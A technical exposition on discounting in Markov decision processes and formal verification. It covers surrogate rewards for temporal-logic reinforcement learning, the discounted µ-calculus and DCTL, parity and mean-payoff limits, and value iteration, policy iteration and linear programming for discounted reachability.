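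This is a worst case, and the gaps in practice seem to be far larger. Palasamudram and colleagues tested a learning algorithm that halves its error tolerance at every stage. On nine benchmark models, its policies reached their final quality at stage 2 in the median case, when the tolerance was still a quarter.

### Training on surrogate rewards

The same thresholds arise when researchers train agents on richer specifications. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) and *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) both use linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for requirements on the order and repetition of events. An automaton runs alongside the MDP and tracks the specification. A run meets the specification if the automaton passes through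 certain accepting steps infinitely often. Training runs are finite, so the agent needs a surrogate reward that it can collect in finite time.

Hahn and colleagues add a new state, which every accepting step enters with probability 1 − ζ, and train the agent to reach it. A run that keeps accepting forever reaches it with probability 1. A run that accepts j times and then never again reaches it with probability 1 − ζ^j, although it violates the specification. The surrogate value, which is the probability of reaching the new state, is therefore too high, whereas a discounted reachability value is too low. The error is at most (1 − ζ) times the mean number of accepting steps before the run settles into its final set of states. By the same argument as for γ, an optimal policy for the surrogate is optimal for the specification once ζ is close enough to 1.

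If some policy meets the specification with certainty, any ζ works in theory, but the choice of ζ mattered in one of their experiments. The agent chooses between two chains of states. The first has accepting steps all along but ends where no more occur, so its true probability of meeting the specification is 0. The second has no accepting steps until it reaches a place where they continue forever, so its true probability is 1. In Q-learning with 20,000 episodes, at low ζ, the agent rated the chains as equally good and mixed them, so it met the specification only half the time. The cause is limited numerical precision. After 20 accepting steps at ζ = 0.5, the first chain would score within a millionth of 1. With ζ closer to 1, the agent chose correctly, though its estimate for the first chain fell to the true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999.

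Bozkurt and colleagues discount in every state, because Q-learning without discounting may converge to a wrong solution when the MDP has end components. They use one factor γ_B in accepting states, where the reward is 1 − γ_B, and another factor γ elsewhere, which must approach 1 faster than γ_B. If the accepting states form an absorbing target, the result is the discounted reachability value. Their proof that the discounted value tends to the true probability uses the inequality V ≥ p · γ^m.

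In the experiments, γ was 0.99999, so even 100 steps outside the accepting states reduced the value by only 0.1%. On a small grid, the shortest route to safety had a 0.2 probability of taking the robot through an unsafe cell, and the trained robot took a longer route without that risk. However, such a high γ can slow convergence, because each exact Bellman update may reduce the error only by a factor of γ. Halving the error takes at most 69 updates at γ = 0.99, but can take about 69,000 at γ = 0.99999.

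Neither method supplies the threshold. Alur and colleagues point out that it depends on the transition probabilities, which the agent does not know, and that practitioners choose a large default. Chang and Bansal (2026) therefore drop discounting in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*. Their algorithm, Quasar, is Q-learning with γ = 1 and the values of terminal states fixed at 1 for targets and 0 for the rest. They prove that it converges to the plain probabilities if no end component contains a non-terminal state. Every run then ends, and the proof uses the expected time to the end in place of the discount factor. Merging each end component into a single state brings any MDP into this form, but a learner that does not know the transitions must first find the end components.

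### Discounting as a preference

The discount is a source of error when we want the plain probability, but the discounted value is the correct measure when the random clock describes a real hazard or when the value of reaching the target falls at a constant rate over time.

*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) builds this preference into the specification language. A run that first reaches its goal at step n scores λ^n, where λ is the discount factor, and a run that first becomes unsafe at step n scores 1 − λ^n. One advantage is that the discounted score can rank policies even when none of them can prevent failure. If a machine is bound to wear out, the plain probability of failure is 1 under every policy, but the discounted score is highest for the policy that makes the machine last longest. Small changes in the transition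 probabilities also have little effect on the discounted score, so an agent can learn a good policy without knowing those probabilities in advance. The drawback of this insensitivity is that the patrol robot, which is certain to crash, scores 0.990 for safety at λ = 0.99.

In their logic, the discount factor can also strongly affect behaviour. Suppose a robot should stay inside a region and also reach a goal outside it. Its score is the lower of the two discounted scores, so the best plan is to stay for n steps, until λ^n has fallen to one half, and then head for the goal. The robot waits about 69 steps at λ = 0.99 and about 693 at λ = 0.999. An engineer who chose λ only to make an algorithm converge would set this delay unintentionally.

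An engineer can judge whether a given γ reflects a real preference by looking at the trade it implies. At γ = 0.99, arriving 20 steps later lowers the value as much as losing 18 out of every 100 successes. If 20 steps take two seconds, few people would give up that many successes to have a robot deliver medicine 20 steps sooner. If the trade is unacceptable, the discount is a training device, and the engineer need not keep it when checking the result. A policy trained at γ = 0.99 still has a plain probability, which is 0.9 for the short route, even though a probability of 1 was available.

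## The theory of de Alfaro, Henzinger and Majumdar

In the previous sections, the discount factor came from either a training algorithm or an engineer's preference. In 2003, Luca de Alfaro, Thomas Henzinger and Rupak Majumdar built a theory of verification on it. Their paper *Discounting the Future in Systems Theory* is about systems that run indefinitely, such as an operating system or a traffic controller. They argue that for these systems, a possible bug in the distant future is less worrying than a possible bug today.

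In ordinary verification, each run either meets a requirement or violates it, no matter how late this happens. De Alfaro (2003) gives two examples in *Quantitative Verification and Control via the Mu-Calculus*, which sets out the joint theory. A run that reaches its target counts as a success even if it takes longer than the system's life expectancy, and a run that leaves the safe set counts as a failure even if it does so long after people have stopped using the system. Jansen compares this to the forecast "It is going to rain", which is always true if one waits long enough.

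With discounting, late events have little effect. If two runs agree on their first k states, either both reach the target at the same step within those states, or neither does. Their discounted values therefore differ by at most γ^k.

De Alfaro and colleagues claim two mathematical benefits. The first is robustness, meaning that a small change in the system changes its values only slightly. If an engineer's model of the patrol robot wrongly sets the chance of a collision to zero, the plain probability of an eventual collision is 0 in the model and 1 in reality, but the discounted values at γ = 0.99 are 0 and 0.0098. The second is computability, meaning that a program can calculate the values to any desired precision. The theory also defines a distance between states, called discounted bisimilarity, which measures how far apart their discounted values can be.

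The theory covers three kinds of model. In a transition system, every action has one certain outcome. Probabilistic systems include Markov chains and MDPs. In a game, a second player also makes choices. This player can represent an opponent or an unpredictable environment.

### Fixpoints

De Alfaro, Henzinger and Majumdar express both requirements and algorithms as fixpoints. A fixpoint of an operation is an input that the operation returns unchanged.

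Suppose a robot can drive from a hall to a corridor and from the corridor to a dock, where it stays. There is also a locked storeroom, and if the robot starts there, it stays there. To find the rooms from which the robot can reach the dock, we start with the empty set. In each round, we replace the current set with the dock and every room that has a move into the current set. The first round gives the dock, the second adds the corridor and the third adds the hall. A fourth round changes nothing, so the set of these three rooms is a fixpoint.

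The set of all four rooms is a fixpoint too. Once the storeroom is in the set, it has a move into the set, so the operation keeps it there. This is the same circularity that gave the undiscounted Bellman equation too many solutions. The correct answer is the least fixpoint, which is contained in all the others. In symbols it is

µx.(dock ∨ pre(x)),

where µ stands for "least fixpoint", ∨ for "or", and pre(x) for the states from which the system can move into x in one step.

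Safety works in the opposite direction. To find the rooms from which the robot can avoid the dock for ever, start with all the rooms and repeatedly remove those that fail. The dock goes first, then the corridor, which leads only to the dock, and then the hall, which leads only to the corridor. The storeroom remains. The empty set is also a fixpoint of this operation, so here the correct answer is the greatest one:

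νx.(safe ∧ pre(x)),

where ν stands for "greatest fixpoint" and ∧ for "and". The µ-calculus is the language of all formulas built from such parts. Each formula doubles as an algorithm, since repeating its operation computes its answer.

To handle probabilities, the theory replaces sets of states with functions that give each state a number between 0 and 1. "Or" becomes the maximum of two numbers, "and" becomes the minimum, and pre(x) becomes the highest expected value of x after one transition. The reachability formula is then the Bellman equation for Pmax, and µ selects its least solution.

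In a game, pre(x) is the highest expected value that the first player can guarantee against every choice of the second. De Alfaro's example is a game called matchbit. In each round, both players secretly choose 0 or 1. If the choices match, the game moves to the goal, and otherwise they play another round. The first player can't guarantee that every run reaches the goal, because the second player might choose the opposite bit every time. But if the first player tosses a fair coin, each round succeeds with probability ½, so the probability of eventually reaching the goal is 1.

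### Discounting inside the formula

De Alfaro, Henzinger and Majumdar attach the discount to pre, the part of the formula that looks one step ahead. Discounted reachability becomes

µx.(goal ∨ γ · pre(x)).

Outside the goal, this is the discounted Bellman equation. In matchbit, the value x of a game still in progress satisfies x = γ(½ + ½x), so x = γ/(2 − γ), which is 0.818 at γ = 0.9. Repeating the operation from 0 gives 0.45, 0.6525, 0.744 and so on, converging to 0.818.

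For safety, a run that first leaves the safe set after k transitions scores 1 − γ^k, and a run that never leaves it scores 1. This is 1 minus the discounted reachability score for the unsafe states. If x is the reachability value after the next transition, the complement of γx is

1 − γx = (1 − γ) + γ(1 − x).

The discounted safety formula is therefore

νx.(safe ∧ ((1 − γ) + γ · pre(x))).

The extra term 1 − γ appears because a run that the random clock stops while the system is still safe counts as a success for safety, whereas a run stopped before the goal counts as a failure for reachability. In matchbit, the second player wants to avoid the goal and can guarantee a discounted safety value of 1 − 0.818 = 0.182.

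With γ below 1, each formula has only one fixpoint, so µ and ν give the same answer. The difference between them now lies in how one discounts. In the reachability formula, for example, the storeroom has value 0, like the failed state in the retry chain. In the safety formula its equation is x = (1 − γ) + γx, whose only solution is 1. These values are the same for every γ below 1, so their limits as γ approaches 1 are also 0 and 1, which are the least and greatest solutions of the undiscounted equation.

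De Alfaro states this as a general theorem and credits it to his paper with Henzinger and Majumdar. If a variable x occurs only in the form γ · pre(x), letting γ tend to 1 gives the least fixpoint of the undiscounted formula. If x occurs only in the form (1 − γ) + γ · pre(x), the limit is the greatest fixpoint.

### Returning again and again

Many requirements concern repetition. For example, a robot may have to keep returning to its dock to recharge. Formally, the run must visit the dock infinitely often, which is a Büchi condition. The related co-Büchi condition requires that the robot eventually stay in the dock forever.

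There is no single obvious way to discount such conditions. De Alfaro mentions scoring a run by the time until the first visit, by the number of visits, or by the time until the second visit. The discounted µ-calculus supplies a systematic method that uses two factors, β in the dock and α everywhere else. For a given policy, the value v satisfies

v(s) = (1 − β) + β · (expected value after the next transition) if s is the dock, and otherwise

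v(s) = α · (expected value after the next transition).

This is again a random clock, but its speed can depend on where the robot is. At each step, it strikes with probability 1 − β if the robot is in the dock and 1 − α otherwise. The value is the probability that the clock strikes while the robot is in the dock.

Take a robot that alternates for ever between the dock and the corridor. Starting in the dock, its value is

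v = (1 − β) / (1 − αβ).

With α = 0.999 and β = 0.9 this is 0.991, because the clock is far more likely to strike while the robot is in the dock. Swapping the two factors gives 0.0099. If α tends to 1 first and β afterwards, the value tends to 1, which is the probability that the robot visits the dock infinitely often. If β tends to 1 first, the value tends to 0, which is the probability that the robot stays there forever from some point on.

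The same calculation for other robots shows why one factor isn't enough. All the robots in the table start in the dock.

| Behaviour of the robot | α tends to 1 first | β tends to 1 first | One shared factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates between dock and corridor | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Docks once every 1,000 steps | 1 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Stays in the dock for ever | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaves and never returns | 0 | 0 | 0 |

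If α tends to 1 first, the limit shows whether the robot keeps returning to the dock. If β tends to 1 first, it shows whether the robot settles there. If α and β are equal, the limit is the long-run share of time the robot spends in the dock. This share is close to 0 for the robot that docks once every 1,000 steps, although it meets the requirement to keep returning as fully as the first robot does.

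According to de Alfaro, the order of the limits matches the order of µ and ν in the undiscounted formula, and the result holds for games as well as single runs. Bozkurt and colleagues use the same pair of equations in their rewards for training on temporal logic, with accepting states in place of the dock. This explains why their discount factor has to approach 1 faster outside the accepting states than inside them.

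Parity conditions extend the idea to more than two kinds of state. Each state carries a whole number, and a run meets the condition if the largest number that occurs infinitely often is even. If the dock has a 2, giving every other state a 1 yields the Büchi condition, and giving them a 3 yields the co-Büchi condition. Any requirement that a finite automaton can monitor on infinite runs reduces to a parity condition. Each number has its own discount factor, and the factor for the largest number tends to 1 last. While that factor is still below 1 and the others are practically 1, nearly all the chance of the clock striking lies in the states with the largest number.

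### Shapley's stopping games

*Discounting infinite games but how and why?* (Gimbert and Zielonka, 2004) traces discounting with several factors to Lloyd Shapley's 1953 paper on stochastic games. In these games, two players choose actions at the same time, one pays the other an amount that depends on the state and the actions, and the game moves to a random next state. Each state s also has a fixed probability of ending the game. The expected total payment is the same as in a game that never stops but multiplies all later payments by 1 minus that probability each time it passes through s.

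Shapley's stopping probability can differ from state to state. A robot that breaks down with probability 0.01 per step on a smooth floor and 0.05 on gravel fits his model, but no single discount factor γ describes it. Later papers and textbooks on discounted games used one factor throughout because, as Gimbert and Zielonka explain, extra factors seemed to add only clutter, but the extra factors became useful for parity conditions.

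Gimbert and Zielonka write the payoff of a run as

Σ (1 − λₙ) · λ₀ · λ₁ · … · λₙ₋₁ · rₙ, summed over n = 0, 1, 2, …

Here rₙ is the reward at step n, and λₙ is the discount factor for that step's transition. Shapley's version lacks the term 1 − λₙ. Including this term makes the payoff a weighted average of the rewards, so it stays bounded as the discount factors tend to 1. If the robot receives a reward of 1 in the dock and 0 elsewhere, with discount factors β and α, we recover the two equations for repeated visits.

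Gimbert and Zielonka call two restrictions in the 2003 theory needless. The theory allows only rewards of 0 and 1, and when factors tend to 1, it requires all transitions that share a factor to have the same reward. The last column of the table breaks the second restriction, since the dock and the corridor share a factor but have rewards of 1 and 0. The limit in that column is a mean payoff, the long-run average reward per step. Work by Bewley and Kohlberg and by Mertens and Neyman had already shown that discounted games with one factor approach mean-payoff games in this way, even with two players.

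The payments can also vary while the factors stay separate. Suppose the dock pays 3, the corridor pays −2, and the robot alternates between them. If α tends to 1 before β, the payoff tends to 3, the payment of the higher-ranked state that the robot keeps visiting. This is like a parity game in which the winning number determines an amount of money instead of a win or a loss. Parity games and mean-payoff games, whose exact relationship had been unclear, are therefore limits of the same formula.

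Gimbert and Zielonka doubt that the µ-calculus could have produced this unification, because mean-payoff games involve operations that, like adding 1 to a number, may have no fixpoint. Their short paper sketches the connection and leaves its development to a longer paper. Their criticism concerns the theory's scope rather than its correctness. Rewards of 0 and 1 are sufficient for verifying reachability, safety or repeated visits.

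### Values of states and values of runs

A discounted requirement assigns a score to each run, such as γ^T for reachability. The algorithm instead updates the value of each state from the values of its successors. De Alfaro proves that, for a class of formulas he calls strongly deterministic, the value computed at each state is the highest expected score that the player can guarantee from there. In these formulas, every µ and ν comes at the front, and the remaining parts can combine only in restricted ways. The formulas for reachability, safety and parity are all strongly deterministic.

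Outside this class, the approaches can disagree even without probabilities or discounting. De Alfaro gives an abstract example, which can be pictured as a server with one reboot pending. The server is up, and the operator may start the reboot at any time or never. The reboot takes the server down for one step, and afterwards it stays up forever. So on every run, the server is eventually up permanently.

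Suppose a program checks this in two stages. It first finds the states from which the server is certain to stay up forever. The only such state is the one after the reboot. It then finds the states from which the server is certain to reach that state. The initial state isn't among them, because the operator may never start the reboot, so the program rejects the requirement even though every run meets it. The formula for this calculation has one fixpoint as part of an "or" inside another fixpoint, which isn't allowed in the strongly deterministic form.

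### DCTL

Requirements in practice often nest in this way, and engineers can write them in temporal logics. One of the most common is computation tree logic (CTL), which pairs each statement about time, such as "eventually" or "always", with "on some run" or "on every run". In 2004, de Alfaro, Henzinger and Majumdar, together with Marco Faella and Mariëlle Stoelinga, published a discounted version called DCTL, with a longer journal article in 2005. *Model Checking Discounted Temporal Properties* gives robustness as the motive, because an ordinary formula is either true or false and a tiny error in a model can change its truth value.

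In DCTL, every formula has a value from 0 to 1 in each state. This includes basic predicates, so "the battery is full" might have the value 0.5. "Not" turns x into 1 − x, "and" takes the minimum, and a separate operator forms weighted averages. "Eventually" takes the highest discounted value along a run. "Always" takes the lowest value after the discount moves later values closer to 1. A third operator takes the discounted average along the run. On an MDP, "on some run" becomes the expected value under the best policy, and "on every run" becomes the expected value under the worst policy.

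"Eventually φ" can now have two meanings. In the path semantics, one looks at a complete run s₀, s₁, s₂, … and scores it by

max over k of γ^k · φ(s_k),

then averages over runs. In the fixpoint semantics, one solves

u(s) = max{φ(s), γ · (best expected value of u after one transition)}.

If φ is a yes/no target, the path and fixpoint semantics agree. The highest discounted value along a run is γ^T, where T is the time the run first reaches the target, or 0 if it never does, so the path semantics gives the discounted reachability value. In the fixpoint equation, u is 1 on the target. Elsewhere φ(s) is 0 and does not affect the maximum, so the equation reduces to the discounted Bellman equation.

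The path and fixpoint semantics can differ when predicates are graded. Suppose a drone is looking for a landing site and cannot fly back to one it has passed. The site below it has grade 0.5, and the next and last site has grade 1 or 0 with equal probability. At γ = 0.9, a run scores max{0.5, 0.9} = 0.9 if the last site has grade 1 and max{0.5, 0} = 0.5 if it has grade 0. The path semantics averages these scores to 0.7. In the fixpoint semantics, flying on is worth 0.9 × ½ = 0.45, so the value is max{0.5, 0.45} = 0.5.

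The fixpoint value is the solution of an optimal stopping problem. At each state, the drone can land and take the current grade, or continue and have all later grades discounted. Without knowing what comes next, it can achieve at most 0.5. To achieve 0.7, it would have to know the next site's grade in advance, so that it could land now if that site is worthless and fly on if it is good. The path semantics measures the best moment of each run in hindsight, so its value is never lower than the fixpoint value. Foresight doesn't help with a yes/no target, because stopping before reaching the target earns nothing and there is no reason to continue afterwards.

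The ratio of the path value to the fixpoint value has no upper limit. Suppose the first of five sites has grade 0.041, and each later site is equally likely to have 2/0.9 times the grade of the previous one or to be worthless. Once a site is worthless, so are all later ones. Four improvements in a row bring the grade to 1. Flying on is always worth as much as landing, so the fixpoint value is 0.041, while the path value is 0.123. With n possible improvements instead of four, the ratio is 1 + n/2.

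Nesting produces grades even when every basic predicate is yes or no. In CTL, "eventually, eventually goal" means the same as "eventually goal". In the retry chain, the arm's discounted value of reaching the goal is 0.587 at γ = 0.9. With a second "eventually", the fixpoint semantics still gives 0.587, but the path semantics gives 0.741. Under the path semantics, the outer operator treats the starting value of 0.587 as a grade, so a run in which the arm drops the part at once still scores 0.587. An engineer who nests operators therefore has to decide whether a promising state should count when the run later fails.

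### Calculating the two semantics

The path semantics is also harder to optimise. Without discounting, for example, a drone might have to choose between a site whose grade is certain to be 0.6 and one whose grade is 1 or 0 with equal probability. If it has seen nothing useful before, the certain site is better, with an expected score of 0.6 against 0.5. If it has already passed a site with grade 0.5, its score can't fall below 0.5, so the gamble is worth 0.75 and becomes the better choice. The best choice therefore depends on the history, whereas in the fixpoint semantics it depends only on the current state.

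An early version of *Model Checking Discounted Temporal Properties* reports the surprising result that the usual translation into the µ-calculus fails for DCTL on probabilistic systems. The path semantics needs its own procedure, which Jansen describes for Markov chains. The procedure sorts the states by grade. The value of the highest-graded state is its own grade, because no state has a higher one. The procedure then works down the list, following the chain from each state until it reaches a state with a higher grade or until discounting makes improvement impossible. For example, from a state with grade 0.5 at γ = 0.9, even a state with grade 1 helps only if the run reaches it within six transitions, because 0.9⁷ is about 0.478. The procedure does not extend to systems with choices between actions, but no such choices remain when a trained policy selects the actions.

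### Later work

Jansen's own contribution is to move DCTL to continuous time. In the original logic, time is the number of transitions, which works only if all transitions take about equally long. In his models, each transition takes a random time with an exponential distribution, and a value that arrives after time t is multiplied by e^(−αt), where α is now a discount rate. If transitions occur at an average rate of E per second, the expected discount over one transition is

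E / (E + α).

This factor moves closer to 1 as E rises, so engineers don't have to make the correction by hand when a controller speeds up. Jansen proves that, for the fixpoint semantics, one can always convert the continuous-time model into a discrete one with this factor. If states have different rates, the conversion first adds self-loops to make the rates equal.

*A Temporal Logic for Markov Chains* (Jamroga, 2008) extends DCTL by separating the operators for a single run from those that combine runs, so a formula can express the expected or the guaranteed highest value of a quantity. In Jamroga's example, a breeding process has animals of three genetic types, with fitness 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9. Starting from the type with fitness 0.3, the process reaches the type with fitness 0.9 with probability 1, so the expected highest fitness without discounting is 0.9. The guaranteed highest fitness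 is 0.3, because a run can stay with the starting type forever, although with probability 0. Jamroga also adds a comparison operator that returns true or false, so that formulas can contain thresholds.

Discounting was harder to add to linear-time logics, whose formulas describe whole runs without quantifying over them at every step. In *Model checking Quantitative Linear Time Logic*, Faella, Legay and Stoelinga (2008) developed algorithms for graded predicates without discounting and listed the discounted version as an open problem. Their method builds an automaton whose states record a grade for each part of the formula. This works because, without discounting, a formula can take only the grades that occur in the model and their complements. Discounting multiplies a grade by a power of γ that depends on the delay, so a formula can take infinitely many values.

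Later researchers nevertheless developed discounted forms of linear temporal logic, including the one by Alur, Bastani and colleagues that scores a run by λ^n. *Discounting in Strategy Logic* (2023) extends the approach to several agents, each with its own strategy. In one of its examples, agents booking flights compete for the last tickets but may also cooperate to get a group discount, and the value of a booking depends on how long they waited for it.

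## Algorithms for computing discounted reachability values

The examples so far have few enough states to solve by hand. Model checkers handle MDPs with hundreds of thousands of states or more, using value iteration, policy iteration or linear programming. Without discounting, all three methods need extra precautions, most of which are unnecessary when the discount factor is below 1.

### The contraction property

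Let x assign a number to every state, with 1 on the target. The discounted Bellman operator B turns x into a new assignment Bx, which is again 1 on the target and elsewhere is

(Bx)(s) = max over actions a of γ · Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′).

The discounted value V is a fixed point of the Bellman operator B. To compute the value of the best policy, B takes the maximum over actions, and for the worst policy it takes the minimum instead. For a fixed policy, B uses neither.

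The distance d between two assignments x and y is the largest gap between their values at any state. The earlier proof that the Bellman equation has only one solution compared two solutions, but its reasoning holds for any two assignments. Averaging over successors and taking the maximum over actions cannot increase the distance, and multiplying by γ shrinks it, so the distance between Bx and By is at most γd. B is therefore a contraction, which is an operator that multiplies every distance by at most a fixed factor below 1.

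This property also provides a way to find the solution V, which is to apply B repeatedly, starting from any assignment. If the first application changes the values by at most δ, the second changes them by at most γδ, the third by at most γ²δ, and so on. These changes have a finite sum, so the values converge. The limit must be V because B leaves it unchanged.

### Value iteration

Value iteration runs this procedure for finitely many rounds. In the retry chain at γ = 0.9, goal has value 1 and failed has value 0, and each round replaces the value x of start by 0.27 + 0.54x. Starting from 0, the values are 0.27, 0.4158, 0.4945, 0.5370 and 0.5600, rising towards 0.587. After n rounds, the value equals the credit from runs that succeed within n attempts.

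All values lie between 0 and 1, so the error is at most 1 initially and at most γ^n after n rounds. This bound guarantees an error of at most 10^−6 after 1,375 rounds at γ = 0.99 and after 13,809 at γ = 0.999. The table compares the bound with the number of rounds that two of the earlier examples need.

| γ | Bound for any model | Retry chain | Patrol robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 132 | 22 | 65 |
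| 0.99 | 1,375 | 26 | 906 |
| 0.999 | 13,809 | 27 | 10,375 |

The retry chain converges quickly because each attempt has a 40% chance of settling the outcome. The patrol robot almost always continues after a step, so only the discount reduces the error, and the error bound is close to the actual error.

A program can usually stop before the bound requires it to, by looking at how much the values still change. Let δ be the largest change in the latest round and e the error after it. The error before the round was at most e + δ, and the round multiplied it by at most γ. Hence e ≤ γ(e + δ), which gives

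e ≤ γδ / (1 − γ).

The iteration therefore guarantees an error of at most ε if it continues until no value changes by more than ε(1 − γ)/γ. For ε = 10^−6, this threshold is about 10^−8 at γ = 0.99. Stopping when the changes fall below ε is a mistake that matters more as γ approaches 1. For the patrol robot at γ = 0.9999, a program that stops at changes of 10^−6 returns 0.495 instead of the correct value, 0.500.

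Values that start from 0 never fall, so the same inequality also gives an upper bound. In the tenth round at γ = 0.9, the retry chain's value rises by 0.00105 to 0.5857. The true value is therefore between 0.5857 and 0.5857 + 9 × 0.00105 ≈ 0.5952.

Many programs use the Gauss–Seidel variant, which overwrites each value immediately instead of keeping the old values until the end of the round. The same error bounds apply, and this variant can be much faster if the program visits the states in a good order. In a corridor of ten rooms, for instance, updating outward from the target propagates the target's value through all ten rooms in one round.

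A small error in the values can lead to a larger loss in the policy chosen from them. If every value is within ε of V and the policy picks the action that looks best according to those values, the action chosen at each step can be worse than the best one by up to 2γε. The discounted losses add up to at most 2γε/(1 − γ), which is about 0.0002 for ε = 10^−6 and γ = 0.99.

Value iteration can take arbitrarily many rounds to find an exactly optimal policy. Suppose a dispatcher sends each part either to the retry arm, with value 0.587 at γ = 0.9, or to a machine that makes a single attempt and has a very slightly lower value. Value iteration computes the machine's value in one round but approaches the arm's value from below, so it selects the machine until its estimate for the arm exceeds the machine's value. Each further decimal place on which the two values agree adds about four rounds, although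 the model still has only five states. An algorithm is strongly polynomial if its number of arithmetic operations is bounded by a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, whatever the probabilities and rewards. *Randomized Linear Programming Solves the Discounted Markov Decision Problem* (2017) restates the known result that value iteration is not strongly polynomial. *Strong Polynomiality of the Value Iteration Algorithm for Computing Nearly Optimal Policies* (2020) shows that it is strongly polynomial if a nearly optimal policy is enough.

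### Solving a fixed policy exactly

For a fixed policy, such as a trained network, the Bellman equation is a system of linear equations. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities between states outside the target, and let b(s) be the probability that the next transition from s enters the target. Then V = γb + γPV, so

V = (I − γP)^−1 · γb = γb + γ²Pb + γ³P²b + …

Here I is the identity matrix, and the k-th term of the series is the credit for arriving on exactly the k-th transition. Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick (2010), in *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games*, use the same formula for general discounted costs and note that the inverse always exists. Without discounting, the inverse may not exist, because the failed state's equation becomes x = x and the system has no unique solution.

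Solving the system by Gaussian elimination takes a number of operations cubic in the number of states. For very large chains, programs therefore often use value iteration, which needs only one pass over the transitions per round.

### Policy iteration

When the policy is not fixed, policy iteration repeatedly computes the value V^π of the current policy π exactly, then switches each state to the action with the highest value of γ · Σ P(s, a, s′) · V^π(s′), keeping the current action if it ties for best. It stops when no state's action changes.

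For the retry arm with the extra action wait and γ = 0.9, suppose the algorithm starts with the policy that waits forever, which has value 0. Trying once and then waiting forever gives 0.27, so the algorithm switches to the policy that always tries. That policy has value 0.587, and waiting one step before following it would give only 0.528, so the algorithm stops with the exact answer after evaluating two policies.

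A switch never makes a policy worse. By construction, one update under the new policy gives values at least as high as V^π. Further updates never lower them, and they converge to the new policy's value. Since there are finitely many policies and each change is an improvement, the algorithm must stop. When it does, V^π satisfies the Bellman equation, whose only solution is V.

This last step can fail without discounting. Suppose we want the minimum probability that the arm succeeds, and we start with the policy that always tries, which has value 0.75. Waiting one step and then returning to that policy also gives 0.75, so the algorithm finds no improvement and stops, even though the true minimum is 0. At γ = 0.9, waiting one step lowers the value from 0.587 to 0.528, so the algorithm switches to waiting and finds the correct minimum.

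How many rounds can policy iteration take? Yinyu Ye proved in 2011 that, for a fixed γ, it is strongly polynomial. With n states and m actions in total, his bound on the number of rounds is of order

(mn / (1 − γ)) · log(n / (1 − γ)).

Hansen and colleagues removed the factor n in front of the logarithm and extended the result to games in which two players take turns.

A bound on the number of rounds of policy iteration follows from the loss of each action, which is the value an agent gives up by taking the action once and acting optimally afterwards. Let L be the largest loss of any action in the initial policy. The agent loses at most L per step, discounted, so the policy's value is at most L/(1 − γ) below the optimal value V. Each round of policy iteration improves the values at least as much as a round of value iteration would, so after k rounds the shortfall is at most γ^k · L/(1 − γ).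 A policy that still uses the action with loss L has a shortfall of at least L at that state. Once γ^k is below 1 − γ, the shortfall is smaller than L, so no later policy uses that action. At γ = 0.99 this takes 459 rounds. Repeating the argument with the worst remaining action gives a total of at most 459 rounds for each action that is not optimal.

The bound grows without limit as γ approaches 1, and so can the number of rounds. *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) constructs deterministic MDPs with at most two actions per state on which policy iteration takes exponentially many rounds, with successive policies encoding increasing binary numbers. In these examples, 1 − γ is less than 4^−N, where N is the number of states. A variant called Dantzig's rule, which changes only the action that offers the largest improvement, avoids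 this exponential growth on deterministic MDPs for every γ. The choice of which state to change matters, because *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (2013) mentions another variant that changes the action in one state at a time and can take exponentially many rounds at any γ.

These deterministic examples depend on rewards along the way, so they cannot occur in discounted reachability. Without randomness, V(s) is γ to the power of the shortest distance from s to the target. After k rounds, policy iteration has the right value at every state within k transitions of the target, so it needs at most as many rounds as there are states. This argument fails when transitions are random, because a small probability of jumping to the target can act as a reward.

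*Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_\infty$ Robust MDPs* (2026) extends the results for fixed γ to robust MDPs, in which the transition probabilities are uncertain, for one common way of describing that uncertainty. According to *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026), an earlier lower bound shows that hard cases for policy iteration on general MDPs can remain hard after small random changes to the numbers.

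### Linear programming

A linear program minimises or maximises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear inequalities. For the best discounted value, the unknowns are the values x(s), with x(s) = 1 on the target, and the program is

minimise Σ x(s), subject to x(s) ≥ γ · Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′) for every s outside the target and every action a.

For the arm that can wait, the constraints at start are x ≥ 0.9x and x ≥ 0.27 + 0.54x. The smallest x that satisfies both is 0.587.

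Linear programming takes time polynomial in the input size, including the number of digits in the probabilities, even when γ is part of the input. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* calls this "not particularly comforting", because the algorithms with proven polynomial running times are impractical for most MDPs. The simplex method, the usual practical alternative, is closely related to policy iteration. With Dantzig's rule, it changes one action at a time, while ordinary policy iteration changes several at once.

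For verification tools the usual choice is value iteration. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) gives scalability and performance as the reasons.

### Two tests for a claimed bound

All the methods above compute V. Checking a bound on V that somebody else has computed is easier. Let u be any function that assigns a number to each state, with u at least 1 on the target. If

u(s) ≥ (Bu)(s) at every state,

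then u is an upper bound on V everywhere. The reason is that B preserves order, so larger inputs give larger outputs. Applying it to both sides gives Bu ≥ B²u, then B²u ≥ B³u, and so on. The sequence starts at u, never rises and converges to V, so V cannot be above u. By the same argument, a function l with l(s) ≤ (Bl)(s) at every state is a lower bound on V.

For the arm that can wait, at γ = 0.9, suppose u = 0.6 and l = 0.58 at start, and both are 0 at failed. The update of u at start is the larger of 0.54 and 0.594, which is below 0.6. The update of l is the larger of 0.522 and 0.5832, which is above 0.58. Both tests succeed, so V at start lies between 0.58 and 0.6. The check takes one pass over the model and does not depend on how u and l were produced, so an engineer can test functions from an unreliable program or a neural network.

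Adding a constant can also repair a function u that narrowly fails the upper test. If Bu exceeds u by at most δ at any state, raising u by c raises its update by at most γc, so the raised function passes when δ + γc ≤ c. The smallest such c is δ/(1 − γ). For example, if u violates the test by at most 0.0001 at γ = 0.99, adding 0.01 everywhere makes it a valid upper bound. Subtracting 0.01 likewise repairs a function that violates the lower test by at most 0.0001.

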